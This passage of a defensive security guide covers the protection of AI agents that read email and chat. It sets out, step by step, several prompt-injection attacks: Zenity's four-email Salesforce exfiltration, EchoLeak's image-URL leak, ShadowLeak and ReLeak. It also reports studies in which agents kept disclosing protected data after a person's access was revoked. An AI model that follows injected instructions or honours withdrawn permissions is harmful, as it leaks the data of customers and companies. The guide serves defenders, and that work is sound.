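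GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) describes another BlueBubbles flaw, which let people whom an operator had approved only for direct messages trigger the agent in groups too. The advisory rates the flaw at 4.3 and calls it an inconsistency with limited consequences, since strangers still couldn't trigger the agent. At the furniture company, though, it would let a bookkeeper with permission to ask about invoices in private start runs in a group where staff discuss other suppliers. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.26. The iMessage connection had the same problem.

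These flaws belong to a large group. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories for OpenClaw between January and April 2026, of which 119 concerned its connections to chat platforms. They blame the lack of shared code for checking identities or webhooks, since developers wrote each of the 15 connections separately. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of security reports about OpenClaw, also found that access problems were the largest category, at 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified. Both counts partly reflect how closely people have examined this popular system, so they don't show that OpenClaw is less secure than its competitors.

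Operators make mistakes too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) points out that OpenClaw's permission rules can apply to the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and that the rules for which takes priority are complicated. An automatic audit may miss an error because it can't determine what the operator meant to allow. Operators can check more directly by messaging the agent from an account that shouldn't have access, once privately and once in a group, and repeating this after every update.

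### Removing old entries

A correct entry can become wrong without anyone changing it. The bookkeeper may leave the supplier and keep the same Telegram account, or a phone company may reassign an old number. The manager should record who each entry belongs to, why that person needs access and when she last confirmed it. She could review the list every three months and remove anyone who no longer needs access.

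Removing someone may take more than one deletion. OpenClaw combines the list in its configuration with a separate store of senders approved through pairing, so deleting the bookkeeper from the configuration may leave the pairing approval in place. The bookkeeper may also be on the lists for other channels. Operators can avoid some of this work with access groups, which let several channels share one list of people's account numbers. If the person who left knew a webhook secret, the company should replace it too.

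The agent may also keep acting on permissions that have ended. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of agent software and model in simulated communities whose members and roles changed. The agents could see the current membership and received notice of each change. In scenarios where a member had been removed, they still disclosed protected information in 47% of trials on average. Of 795 failures that the study classified after changes of all kinds, 19.4% involved an agent still honouring a withdrawn permission, and 29.9% involved an agent carrying on with earlier jobs or remembered work.

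With one model, instructions to respect the boundaries reduced disclosures on OpenClaw from 83% to 59% across all the scenarios, but on another agent system, Hermes, the rate stayed at 96%. The agents could access the information throughout, so these tests measure the agents' restraint, not how well a check in code would work. When the manager removes the bookkeeper, she should also end the bookkeeper's session, delete any notes the agent kept about what the bookkeeper is allowed to have, and cancel scheduled tasks that send the bookkeeper anything.

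### How the risk grows with the list

Every account on the list is one that an intruder could take over. Let n be the number of senders and p the chance that somebody takes over any one sender's account within a year. If takeovers are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 40 senders and an assumed p of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

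| Senders on the list | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 40 | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 87% |

If 15 of the 40 senders no longer need access, removing them lowers the chance from 33% to 22% at p = 1%. Leaving all 40 on the list for five years raises it to 87%.

Real takeovers probably aren't independent, because an intruder in one supplier's account can use it to deceive the others. For the same p, this clustering raises both the chance of a year with no takeovers and the chance of several happening together. The expected number is still np, or 0.4 a year for 40 senders.

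The formula treats every account alike, although an intruder could do far more damage with some than with others. Suppose the list has 38 suppliers and two people with the manager's permissions. At p = 1%, the chance that an intruder takes over at least one supplier's account is about 32%, but the intruder could see only that supplier's records. The chance that an intruder takes over at least one of the two accounts with the manager's permissions is about 2%. Giving three more colleagues those permissions would raise it to about 5%.

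## Restricting runs started by unknown senders

If the agent on a furniture company's sales inbox accepted mail only from an allowlist, it would turn away potential customers, because people who want a quote have usually never written to the company before. Customer support desks have the same problem. The manager of such an inbox has to let strangers start runs, so she has to limit what those runs can do.

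### Zenity's attack on a customer-service agent

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. When a request reached the inbox, the agent looked up the customer's earlier projects, worked out which consultant should handle it and emailed that consultant the background, all without human involvement. *AgentFlayer*, a two-part article by Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security software for AI agents, describes how its researchers built a simplified replica of the agent and attacked it.

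The replica had a file listing which employee looked after each customer, a tool for reading records in the customer database Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. Any email to the inbox started a run. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the researchers connected the replica to a Salesforce test environment, so the attack didn't touch live customer data.

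They then sent a series of emails containing prompt injections:

1. The first made the agent email them the names of its files.
2. The second made it list its tools.
3. The third used a file name from the first reply, and the agent sent back the whole file.
4. The fourth used what they had learned about the tools. The agent fetched customer records from Salesforce and sent them dozens in a single email.

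Each reply gave the researchers the information they needed to write the next email. An agent that answers any sender lets an attacker probe it the same way, and the company may not notice because the runs happen in the background.

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, paid a bounty of $8,000 and issued a fix on 24 April, after which the researchers' attack emails stopped working. Their tests suggest the fix was mainly a classifier, a program meant to detect prompt injections and keep them from the agent, and they warn that other wordings will get past it. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a collection of slides and demonstrations that includes this attack, reports that the researchers found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, although an agent that only answers questions from public web pages has little to leak.

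Zenity advises anyone who connects an agent to an inbox to list the exact addresses that may trigger it. This is good advice for an agent that serves a few colleagues or suppliers. But McKinsey's agent was meant to take customers' requests, and a list of known customers would have shut out every new customer.

Letting the agent email only the employees in its file would have stopped the leak and left the inbox open. The agent's job was to write to the company's employees, so it had no need to email anyone else. With this limit, the same four emails could at worst have led the agent to send an employee a strange message.

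### Six ways to handle a stranger's email

The manager can choose among six modes, which the table lists roughly in order of how much they let the agent do.

| Mode | What happens | Cost in usefulness | Worst likely result of a malicious email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Software deletes the message before the model sees it | The company loses new customers | None |
| Hold for a person | The message waits in the inbox | Staff do all the work | A person falls for it |
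| Classify only | The model picks a label and code files the message | Nobody gets an answer until a person writes one | The message lands in the wrong folder |
| Draft only | The model writes a reply for a person to check and send | Drafts have gaps, and each one needs reading | A person sends a misleading draft |
| Fixed reply | Code sends a text the manager wrote earlier | The reply doesn't answer the question | The company sends a pointless acknowledgement |
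| Answer from the sender's own records | Code looks up the sender's order and the agent replies | Unusual questions still go to a person | Someone in a customer's mailbox sees that customer's order |

Discarding messages from unknown senders suits an agent that only colleagues should use. Holding them for a manager to review avoids losing new customers but takes time. If sixty strangers write in a day and each message takes two minutes, the manager spends two hours on them and the agent saves her no time. However, she decides on every reply, so each one originates with a human.

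Classifying is the first mode in which a model reads the stranger's text. The model returns one label from a list such as "order", "complaint", "delivery question" and "other". Ordinary code moves the message to the matching folder and rejects any output that isn't on the list. With k labels, a message can lead to only k results, however it is worded. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design in which a model answers yes or no to whether a file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do the same with a real invoice. The model reads each file separately, so one file can't change the answer for another.

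This mode could do much of what Zenity's replica does. The model would pick a name from the list of employees, and code would look up the customer's record using the verified sender address, then forward the record and the email to that employee. The employee would get a raw record rather than a tailored summary, and the attacker would get no reply.

Drafting saves more typing, but the manager has to read each draft carefully before she sends it. The model should write only from the stranger's message and material the company already publishes, such as its catalogue, and leave gaps for everything else. If it could also read private files, the stranger's message could get it to copy from them into the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a vigilant user might miss data hidden in invisible characters. Software can strip out such characters, but keeping private data from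 the model is safer.

A fixed reply tells customers that their message has arrived and when to expect an answer. It should go only to a verified address and contain none of the sender's text. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes website chatbots that emailed conversation transcripts, which let an outsider send phishing mail from a company's support address. The software should also limit each address to one acknowledgement a day, because two automatic systems could otherwise keep answering each other.

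Many people who write to a furniture shop want to know where their order is, and only the last of the six modes allows an answer without a person's help. That mode needs another row in the office table, for customers whose verified address matches an order. Code should use that address to find the order before the run starts, and give the model only the order's status and delivery date. The model then can't request another customer's record, and it doesn't receive any comments staff may have written about this one. For Gmail addresses, where a DMARC pass relies on Google to stop one user from sending mail as another, the company could also ask for the order number.

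Real support agents have misidentified senders. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, found that some agents chose whose account to open from a sender address they had not properly verified. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that hackers asked Meta's support assistant to change the email address on other people's Instagram accounts. The assistant did so, and the new address let the hackers pass the accounts' two-factor login check. The Jerusalem Post describes an earlier demonstration on Salesforce's Einstein, in which fake service requests redirected customers' messages to addresses the attackers controlled.

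A run in this mode should therefore have no tool for changing contact details. A wrong answer about a delivery date does limited damage, whereas a wrong address on file could send the customer's later mail, including password resets, to somebody else.

### Why read-only access is not enough

Operators may overlook that an agent with read-only access to records can still leak them if it can send mail. Zenity's researchers used a tool that reads Salesforce records and a tool that sends mail, and changed nothing in Salesforce. The accounts agent needs only the same two abilities to leak the price agreements.

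Removing the email tool still leaves other ways out. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the official number CVE-2025-32711, leaked data from an assistant that couldn't send email on its own. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack worked:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions that Copilot would follow.
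2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot put an image in its answer, and the image's web address contained private data.
4. The employee's program tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the data in it, to the outsider's server.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for catching prompt injections, its filter for removing outside links and its list of sites from which images could load. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request.

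Aim Labs, which found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft Copilot, gives its account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Anyone who could email an employee could have carried out the attack, and as far as the researchers knew, no administrator's setting would have prevented it. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The repair took five months. According to Aim's co-founder in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

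In EchoLeak, the employee started the run, but nobody at the company decided to send the data. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to exclude outside mail from some of Copilot's answers. This is effective, but an employee who asks about a supplier may get an answer that leaves out information from the supplier's emails.

An agent can also leak data by visiting a web page. In ShadowLeak, another attack from 2025, an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a Gmail inbox and open a web address that contained what it had found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the research agent's own servers, so logs from the user's browser and the company's computers might not show it. A tool that opens web pages can therefore also send data, though most permission lists would class it as read-only.

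Researchers have kept finding new ways to get data out of Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, an attack the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. After one click on a microsoft.com link, it took emails, calendar entries and files from Copilot's search. On 3 December the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the ways data got out as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, the closed environment where such code runs, but the block failed. Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real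 attacks that used them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made".

These were all researchers' demonstrations, but criminals have begun targeting AI assistants too. In October the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

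The furniture company could have a similar leak in draft-only mode. If the agent puts an image in a draft, the manager's mail program may load it when she opens the draft. The software should show her the output of a stranger's run as plain text, without images or clickable links. Images in the stranger's original email can't leak files this way, because the stranger wrote the image addresses before the agent read anything.

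### What else a restricted run must not have

Private data is the most important thing to remove. A run without private data can't leak it, even through a channel nobody has discovered yet. It also satisfies Meta's Rule of Two if it has no access to sensitive systems either.

A short list of tools may not achieve this if the agent's login still gives access to everything. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports on a month of attacks on two workplace agents, which acted with the broad permissions of their service accounts instead of those of the person asking. The manager should therefore use a separate agent for strangers' mail, with an account that can't open the company's files. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends that a model have no more privileges than whoever is interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature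 of AI prompt injection*. For example, it advises keeping privileged tools away from a model that processes outsiders' emails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

In these runs, the agent also shouldn't be able to choose who receives its messages. Code should address each reply only to the verified From address, leaving out anyone the sender copied in. It should ignore the Reply-To header, since a sender can put any address there and DMARC doesn't check it.

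The office table already prevents strangers' runs from saving to memory. Stored text can do harm later even if it doesn't look like an instruction. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Willison (2025) quotes a warning from Google's researchers that an agent may store part of a malicious document as a "fact", which then influences unrelated work. For example, a stranger might mention that Northwood has moved to a new bank. If the agent saved this, it could repeat it when the manager next asked about paying Northwood. The company can still log what happened in strangers' runs, as long as only people read the log.

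If a stranger's email could create a scheduled task, the stranger would keep some control even after the manager blocked their address. AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's builder for workplace agents that became public in July 2026, shows how useful a schedule is to an attacker. Renascence reports that one click on a tampered link created an agent with the victim's access rights, and that this agent checked the attacker's inbox for new instructions every five minutes. The attack began with a click rather than an email to an existing agent, but a stranger's run could do something similar if it had permission to schedule tasks.

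The run must also be unable to start another run with broader permissions. Operators can allow this by accident. Suppose the agent on the sales inbox forwards a stranger's invoice question to the accounts inbox. The forwarded message comes from furniture.example and passes DMARC, so the accounts agent may treat it as a colleague's request. To prevent this, the software has to pass along the original sender's class so that the intersection rule also limits the second run. If the software can't tell who the original sender was, the forwarded message should wait for a person to review it.

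These limits don't restrict how many runs a stranger can start. Each run costs money, and too many messages could delay replies to real customers, so the manager should set a daily maximum for each sender and for all strangers together. Messages above the maximum can wait in the inbox.

### The principle behind the restrictions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They define consequential actions as those with harmful side effects, so the agent may still send a harmless acknowledgement. Its output must also be safe for any person or system that reads it next, so it must not contain text that could manipulate a later run or links that carry private data. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees,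 and they expect attack detection to remain fallible even as it improves.

A case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot illustrates the rule's drawbacks. In the simplest design, a program checks whether each question is about furniture. This rarely hinders customers, but an attacker can put a furniture question and a harmful request in the same message, and the program has to accept or refuse the whole message.

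A stricter design, called the action-selector pattern, compares each message with a list of requests that the developers have approved, and carries out one that is similar enough. An attacker may be able to influence which request the software picks, but presumably every request on the list is safe. The software also blocks honest customers' questions if the developers didn't foresee them. In a third design, the model can rewrite the result in a friendlier form, but the software first removes the customer's message so that it can't affect the wording.

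The furniture company could combine the second and third designs to answer customers from their own records. The model would match the email to an approved request such as "order status", code would fetch the order, and the reply would come from a template or a model that never saw the email. Questions that match no approved request would go to the manager, which is kinder to customers than blocking them.

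Several of the paper's other designs work less well for runs started by strangers. In those designs, the agent plans its actions from a trusted user's request before it reads anything else. A stranger's email comes with no such request, so the manager's standing instruction has to take its place. Separating the model that reads from the model that acts is more useful when a principal has asked for something (see the section on outsiders' text inside a trusted sender's request).

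Google's researchers propose a less strict rule. In an example Willison quotes, once an agent has processed data from a known suspicious source, software might block it from emailing outsiders unless the user approves. This would interrupt the manager less often than a complete ban. But a stranger asking about oak chairs isn't a known suspicious source, and neither was the sender of the EchoLeak email, which looked like ordinary business mail. If the company treated every stranger as suspicious, the rule would protect it, but the manager would have to approve nearly every reply.

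### What the manager has decided in each mode

Restricting a run limits what a stranger can trigger, but it doesn't mean the manager has approved the stranger's request. She decides on a reply when she answers a held message herself, or reads a draft and sends it. When the agent replies by itself, it follows a standing instruction, so it matters how much of the reply she decided in advance.

She decided everything about the fixed acknowledgement in advance except when it would be sent. An order-status reply leaves more open, but she could still have described it before any mail came in, because the recipient and the date come from the order and the rest comes from the template.

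An answer that the model writes freely is harder to defend, even when it draws only on the customer's own order and leaks no private data. The model might agree to a refund or promise delivery by Christmas, and the customer would reasonably treat this as a commitment from the company, although nobody there had decided to make it. The agent should keep such a reply as a draft until the manager has read it.

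## Handling outsiders' text inside a trusted sender's request

The limits on runs triggered by strangers work only when the software identifies the sender as a stranger. But strangers' text also reaches the agent inside messages from people the company trusts, as forwarded emails, attachments and quoted replies.

Suppose the furniture company's outside accountant is a verified approved partner. He forwards a $4,800 invoice from Marlow Varnish, a regular supplier, and writes "please deal with this". The invoice gives a new bank account. His email passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it came from his firm, but those checks don't show who wrote the invoice. If a forger sent it to him, his mail server still signed it as part of his email.

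Under the office table, a partner's run can't pay anyone, so the agent drafts a note for the office manager. She recognises both names and writes back, "Yes, pay Marlow." Her message starts a new run with her permissions. The agent opens the invoice, copies the account number into the payment form and asks her to approve a payment of $4,800 to Marlow Varnish. If she approves it without comparing the account number with an older invoice, the forger gets the money.

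Both senders were genuine and acted reasonably. The manager decided to pay Marlow, but the forger chose the account. Human origination therefore has to cover the important details of an action as well as the decision to take it.

### Who may trigger the agent and whose text it reads

OpenClaw has separate controls for these two things. Trigger authorisation determines who can start a run. Context visibility determines what extra text the model receives with a message, such as quoted replies, earlier messages in a thread and details of forwarded messages. An allowlist controls only who can start a run, unless the operator also changes a setting called `contextVisibility`. OpenClaw's *Groups* lists three options:

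| Setting | Extra text the model receives |
|---|---|
| `all` (the default) | Everything the chat platform supplies, whoever wrote it |
| `allowlist` | Only text from senders on the allowlist |
| `allowlist_quote` | The same, plus the message that the sender explicitly quoted or replied to, whoever wrote it |

For example, a delivery driver who isn't on a group's allowlist can't start a run there. Under the default setting, though, the model may read his earlier messages when a manager asks it a question. OpenClaw selects the agent's tools based only on who made the request, even if the prompt includes other people's text, so the agent could follow an instruction from the driver with the manager's permissions.

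If someone reports that the model can see outsiders' text, OpenClaw treats the report as a suggestion for hardening, not a security bypass by itself. This is defensible because owners often want the agent to read the conversation they are asking about. Operators who choose a stricter setting still depend on the code to enforce it. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41376*, versions of OpenClaw before 2026.3.31 didn't properly check who had written thread and reply messages on the chat network Matrix, so the allowlist failed to filter them.

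None of the three settings would solve the invoice problem if the accountant sent the invoice by chat. With `allowlist`, the software might remove the invoice and leave the agent nothing to process. With `allowlist_quote`, a quoted invoice would arrive with the forger's account number still in it. If the accountant pasted the invoice into his own message, no setting would remove it, because the filter covers only the extra text that the platform supplies. The agent has to read the invoice, so the company needs a way to limit what the invoice can influence.

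### Integrity labels and the check before each tool call

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and uses that record to decide which actions to allow. *SPA* (2026) applies this method to agents that persist across requests. It distinguishes confidentiality tracking, which covers who may receive the data, from integrity tracking, which follows Biba's model and covers how far to trust the data. An integrity label records whether a piece of data came from a trusted source.

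Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out a version for agents. In its simplest form there are two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and the software works as follows:

1. It labels each piece of data that enters the run. The manager's request is T, and the invoice is U.
2. When data are mixed, it gives the result the more restrictive label. If ⊔ stands for mixing, then T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. A summary of ten trusted files and one untrusted email is untrusted.
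3. It gives the model's context, meaning everything the model has received so far, the combined label of its contents. It then gives that label to whatever the model writes, because it can't tell which parts of the context influenced the answer.
4. Before each tool call, it compares the labels with the tool's policy and blocks the call if they don't meet it.
5. After a call, it labels the result according to everything the tool used.

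For a consequential action, the basic policy is:

ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

Here ℓ is the label of the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the details the agent fills in, such as the amount and the account number. A single untrusted detail is enough to block the call. The manager's run would go like this:

| What the agent does | Label of its context | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
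| Reads the manager's request to pay Marlow | T | Available, with her approval |
| Looks Marlow up in the company's supplier list | T | Available, with her approval |
| Opens the invoice | U | Blocked |
| Tries to pay the account on the invoice | U | Blocked |

The agent loses the payment tool partway through a run that the manager started. Under Biba's second policy, a program's level similarly drops when it reads lower-level data. The forger's wording makes no difference, because the software doesn't judge whether the invoice looks suspicious.

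Two labels are too few for the five sender classes in the office table. Costa and colleagues also describe integrity labels that list everyone who could have written the data. When data is mixed, the lists are combined. The company could use these lists to extend the intersection rule, so that a run may use only the tools allowed for every listed writer's class. Nobody has verified who wrote the forwarded invoice, so once the agent opened it, the accountant's run would be limited to the row for unverified strangers, which allows nothing. The manager would probably want an exception that lets the agent draft a note when someone on the allowlist forwarded the text.

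Data the agent has already read stays in its context after the run's permissions are lowered. If it opened the price agreements before the invoice, the forger could ask for them in the invoice's text. Confidentiality labels help by listing the people who may read each piece of data. Mixed data may go only to people on every list. Suppose Northwood's agreement has the label {manager, clerk, Northwood} and another supplier's has {manager, clerk, Alder}. A text that draws on both has the label {manager, clerk}, so the software would stop the agent from sending it to either supplier.

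### Separate models for reading and planning

With these rules alone, the agent can't pay Marlow once it has opened the invoice, even if the invoice is genuine. In 2023, Willison proposed a way around this called the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and calls the tools but doesn't see untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text. The software stores the text in variables, and the planning model refers to them by name.

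FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses this pattern. It hides data from the planning model only if the data would lower the label of the context. With a suitable policy, it could handle the manager's request in four steps:

1. The planning model reads "Yes, pay Marlow" and calls a tool to fetch the invoice. The software stores the text as `#invoice#` and shows the planning model only that name.
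2. The planning model asks the reading model what amount `#invoice#` gives. The software stores the answer as `#amount#`, also with the label U.
3. The planning model looks up Marlow's account number in the company's supplier list, which is trusted.
4. It calls the payment tool with the account number from the list and with `#amount#`.

The basic policy would still block the last step, because the amount is untrusted. But FIDES allows a separate policy for each detail. In an example by Costa and colleagues, the recipient of a message must come from a trusted context, while the body may draw on a web search. The manager could require a trusted account number and accept the invoice's amount if she approves it. The money would then go to the account Marlow has always used, not the forger's. If Marlow really has changed banks, somebody has to confirm the change by phone and update the list.

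Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on a fact about the text, such as whether an email contains an invoice. FIDES can restrict the reading model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list, as in the classify-only mode for strangers' mail, and a policy can let the planning model act on the result. The software should also limit the number of these questions per run, since ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations.

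OpenClaw recommends a simpler arrangement, in which an agent without tools summarises untrusted material and passes the summary to the main agent. This removes most of the stranger's wording, but a summary is free text, and part of an attack could survive in it, so the main agent's software should still treat it as untrusted. OpenClaw also warns that giving each Gmail message its own session doesn't reduce the agent's permissions. Its agents can message one another by default, so an operator who sets up a separate summarising agent also has to restrict messaging between agents.

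CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the two roles more strictly. Its planning model writes the plan as code. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says the plan can't depend on what the tools return during the run. This suits a request such as "pay Marlow the amount on its invoice", where the steps are the same whatever the invoice contains, but not "do what the invoice asks". FIDES lets the planning model read a variable's full contents, but the run's context then becomes untrusted, and the run loses the tools that require a trusted one.

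### What FIDES prevented and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with 36 attacks that an outsider might hide in the data. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Without checks on tool calls, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. Separating the models therefore reduced the number of successful attacks, but the checks were needed to stop them all.

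This perfect score depends on accurate labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text, so its labels may be less accurate. The result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right.

The checks also prevented legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

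| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel because many travel tools were available even in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

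Even a better model couldn't complete all the lost banking tasks. Many of them ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the same kind of request as the accountant's "please deal with this". Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the software then blocks the payment, as Costa and colleagues intended.

### Prudentia and Flowsh

The planning model in FIDES doesn't know the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and lose tools it needs later. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid this. They tell the planning model which label its context has and what each tool requires, and it must explain why it needs to open a variable before it does so. They ran AgentDojo again with newer models, and these are the results with GPT-5:

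| Agent | Tasks completed without asking anyone | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary with labels and checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

By this measure, labels save work, because the agent needs to ask a person only when a call fails the check. The comparison assumes that without labels a person would approve every consequential action, which is stricter than what many companies do. Prudentia also uses far more computation. With GPT-4o, it cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the ordinary agent with labels. That is trivial for an office that handles a few dozen invoices a day.

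Prudentia also needed no human help with the tasks it finished on WASP, a test in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit, and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. The legitimate tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never needed to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

Part of Prudentia's saving comes from endorsement, in which a person changes a piece of data from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a list of ten jobs. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. Otherwise it would need ten approvals. Endorsement is sensible here if the user has read the list and wants everything on it done. It would be a mistake with the forwarded invoice. The manager might endorse the invoice because she trusts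 the accountant, but that would make the forger's account number trusted too, so she should endorse only text she would have been willing to write herself.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended labels to the shell, the command line through which an agent can run almost any program. Nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do, so Flowsh tracks which files and websites the command uses. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and checks each network request before sending it. A request may go out if the command has used only trusted data, or if its destination is allowed to receive everything the command has read.

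Flowsh was tested with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks, each run three times. The attack tests assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after reading the attacker's text. With nobody available to approve anything, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached a model and completed 58.8% of the legitimate runs. An agent without restrictions completed 94.1%, but all 51 attacks on it succeeded.

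Flowsh's failures were concentrated in one kind of task:

| Data the task needs | Runs completed with nobody to approve | Runs completed with an ideal approver |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Some untrusted, none private | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted, some private | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

Accounts work usually belongs in the last row, since it combines other companies' invoices with the company's own records. These are small numbers from tasks the researchers designed, but they suggest that an accounts agent with strict checks would often have to wait for the manager. On separate programming tasks, where less of the data was private, Flowsh completed 61.8% of runs without approvals, compared with 77.9% for the unrestricted agent.

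### Who assigns the labels

Deciding which text to trust can be hard. The accountant's email, for example, contains both his own sentence and the forged invoice. A mail program usually puts a line such as "Forwarded message" between them, but this is only a convention. If he retyped the bank details in his own sentence, the software could not detect that they came from someone else. It is safer to label the whole email as untrusted and trust only the sender's verified address. Costa and colleagues suggest relying on DMARC for this verification. The reading model could then match his sentence to one of a few approved requests, such as "process an invoice".

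Labels can also be wrong for data that looks factual. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which were untrusted, but gave the planning model the amounts and dates. The model flagged one large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, because the amounts had the label T. But an outsider who can choose a transaction's amount can influence such a decision without writing any text.

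Software can also label too much as untrusted. Because it can't tell which inputs influenced a result, it gives the result the labels of all of them, and over a long run almost everything ends up untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels "label creep" and removes them by estimating which inputs mattered. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any of the seven methods it was compared with, the best of which removed 38.3%. It let no attack through an integrity policy, but it did remove the labels from a small share of the data that attacks had influenced. Estimating influence can therefore remove labels that should have stayed, which weakens the main advantage of labels over attack detectors.

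### Requests that leave the decision to the invoice

"Please deal with this" is a difficult request because the agent has to work out what to do from the invoice. If the agent lets the invoice's text determine its action, no labelling scheme can prevent a forger from determining it too. The manager can avoid this problem with a more specific request, such as "pay Marlow's latest invoice to the account we have on file". She has then chosen the action, the recipient and the account, and the agent takes only the amount from the invoice. A standing instruction with the same wording would work for invoices that the accountant forwards, with the agent preparing each payment for her approval.

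When a task depends on the untrusted text, the software has to block the task or ask somebody (see the section on approving consequential actions). For example, a customer's email might ask for three changes to an order. The agent can draft all three, but it can't tell from the labels whether the company wants to agree to them.

### Labels that disappear between runs

A label protects the company only while it stays attached to the data. If the agent saved the forger's account number in its notes as plain text, a later run that read the note would still count as trusted. If the software stored the label with the note, it would lower that run's permissions.

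Flowsh saves each file's label in the file system, where it remains after the run ends and the computer restarts. A file without a label gets a default, which should be untrusted. The label would probably be lost if someone emailed the file or copied it to a service that doesn't store labels, so anything that comes back from outside should get the default too.

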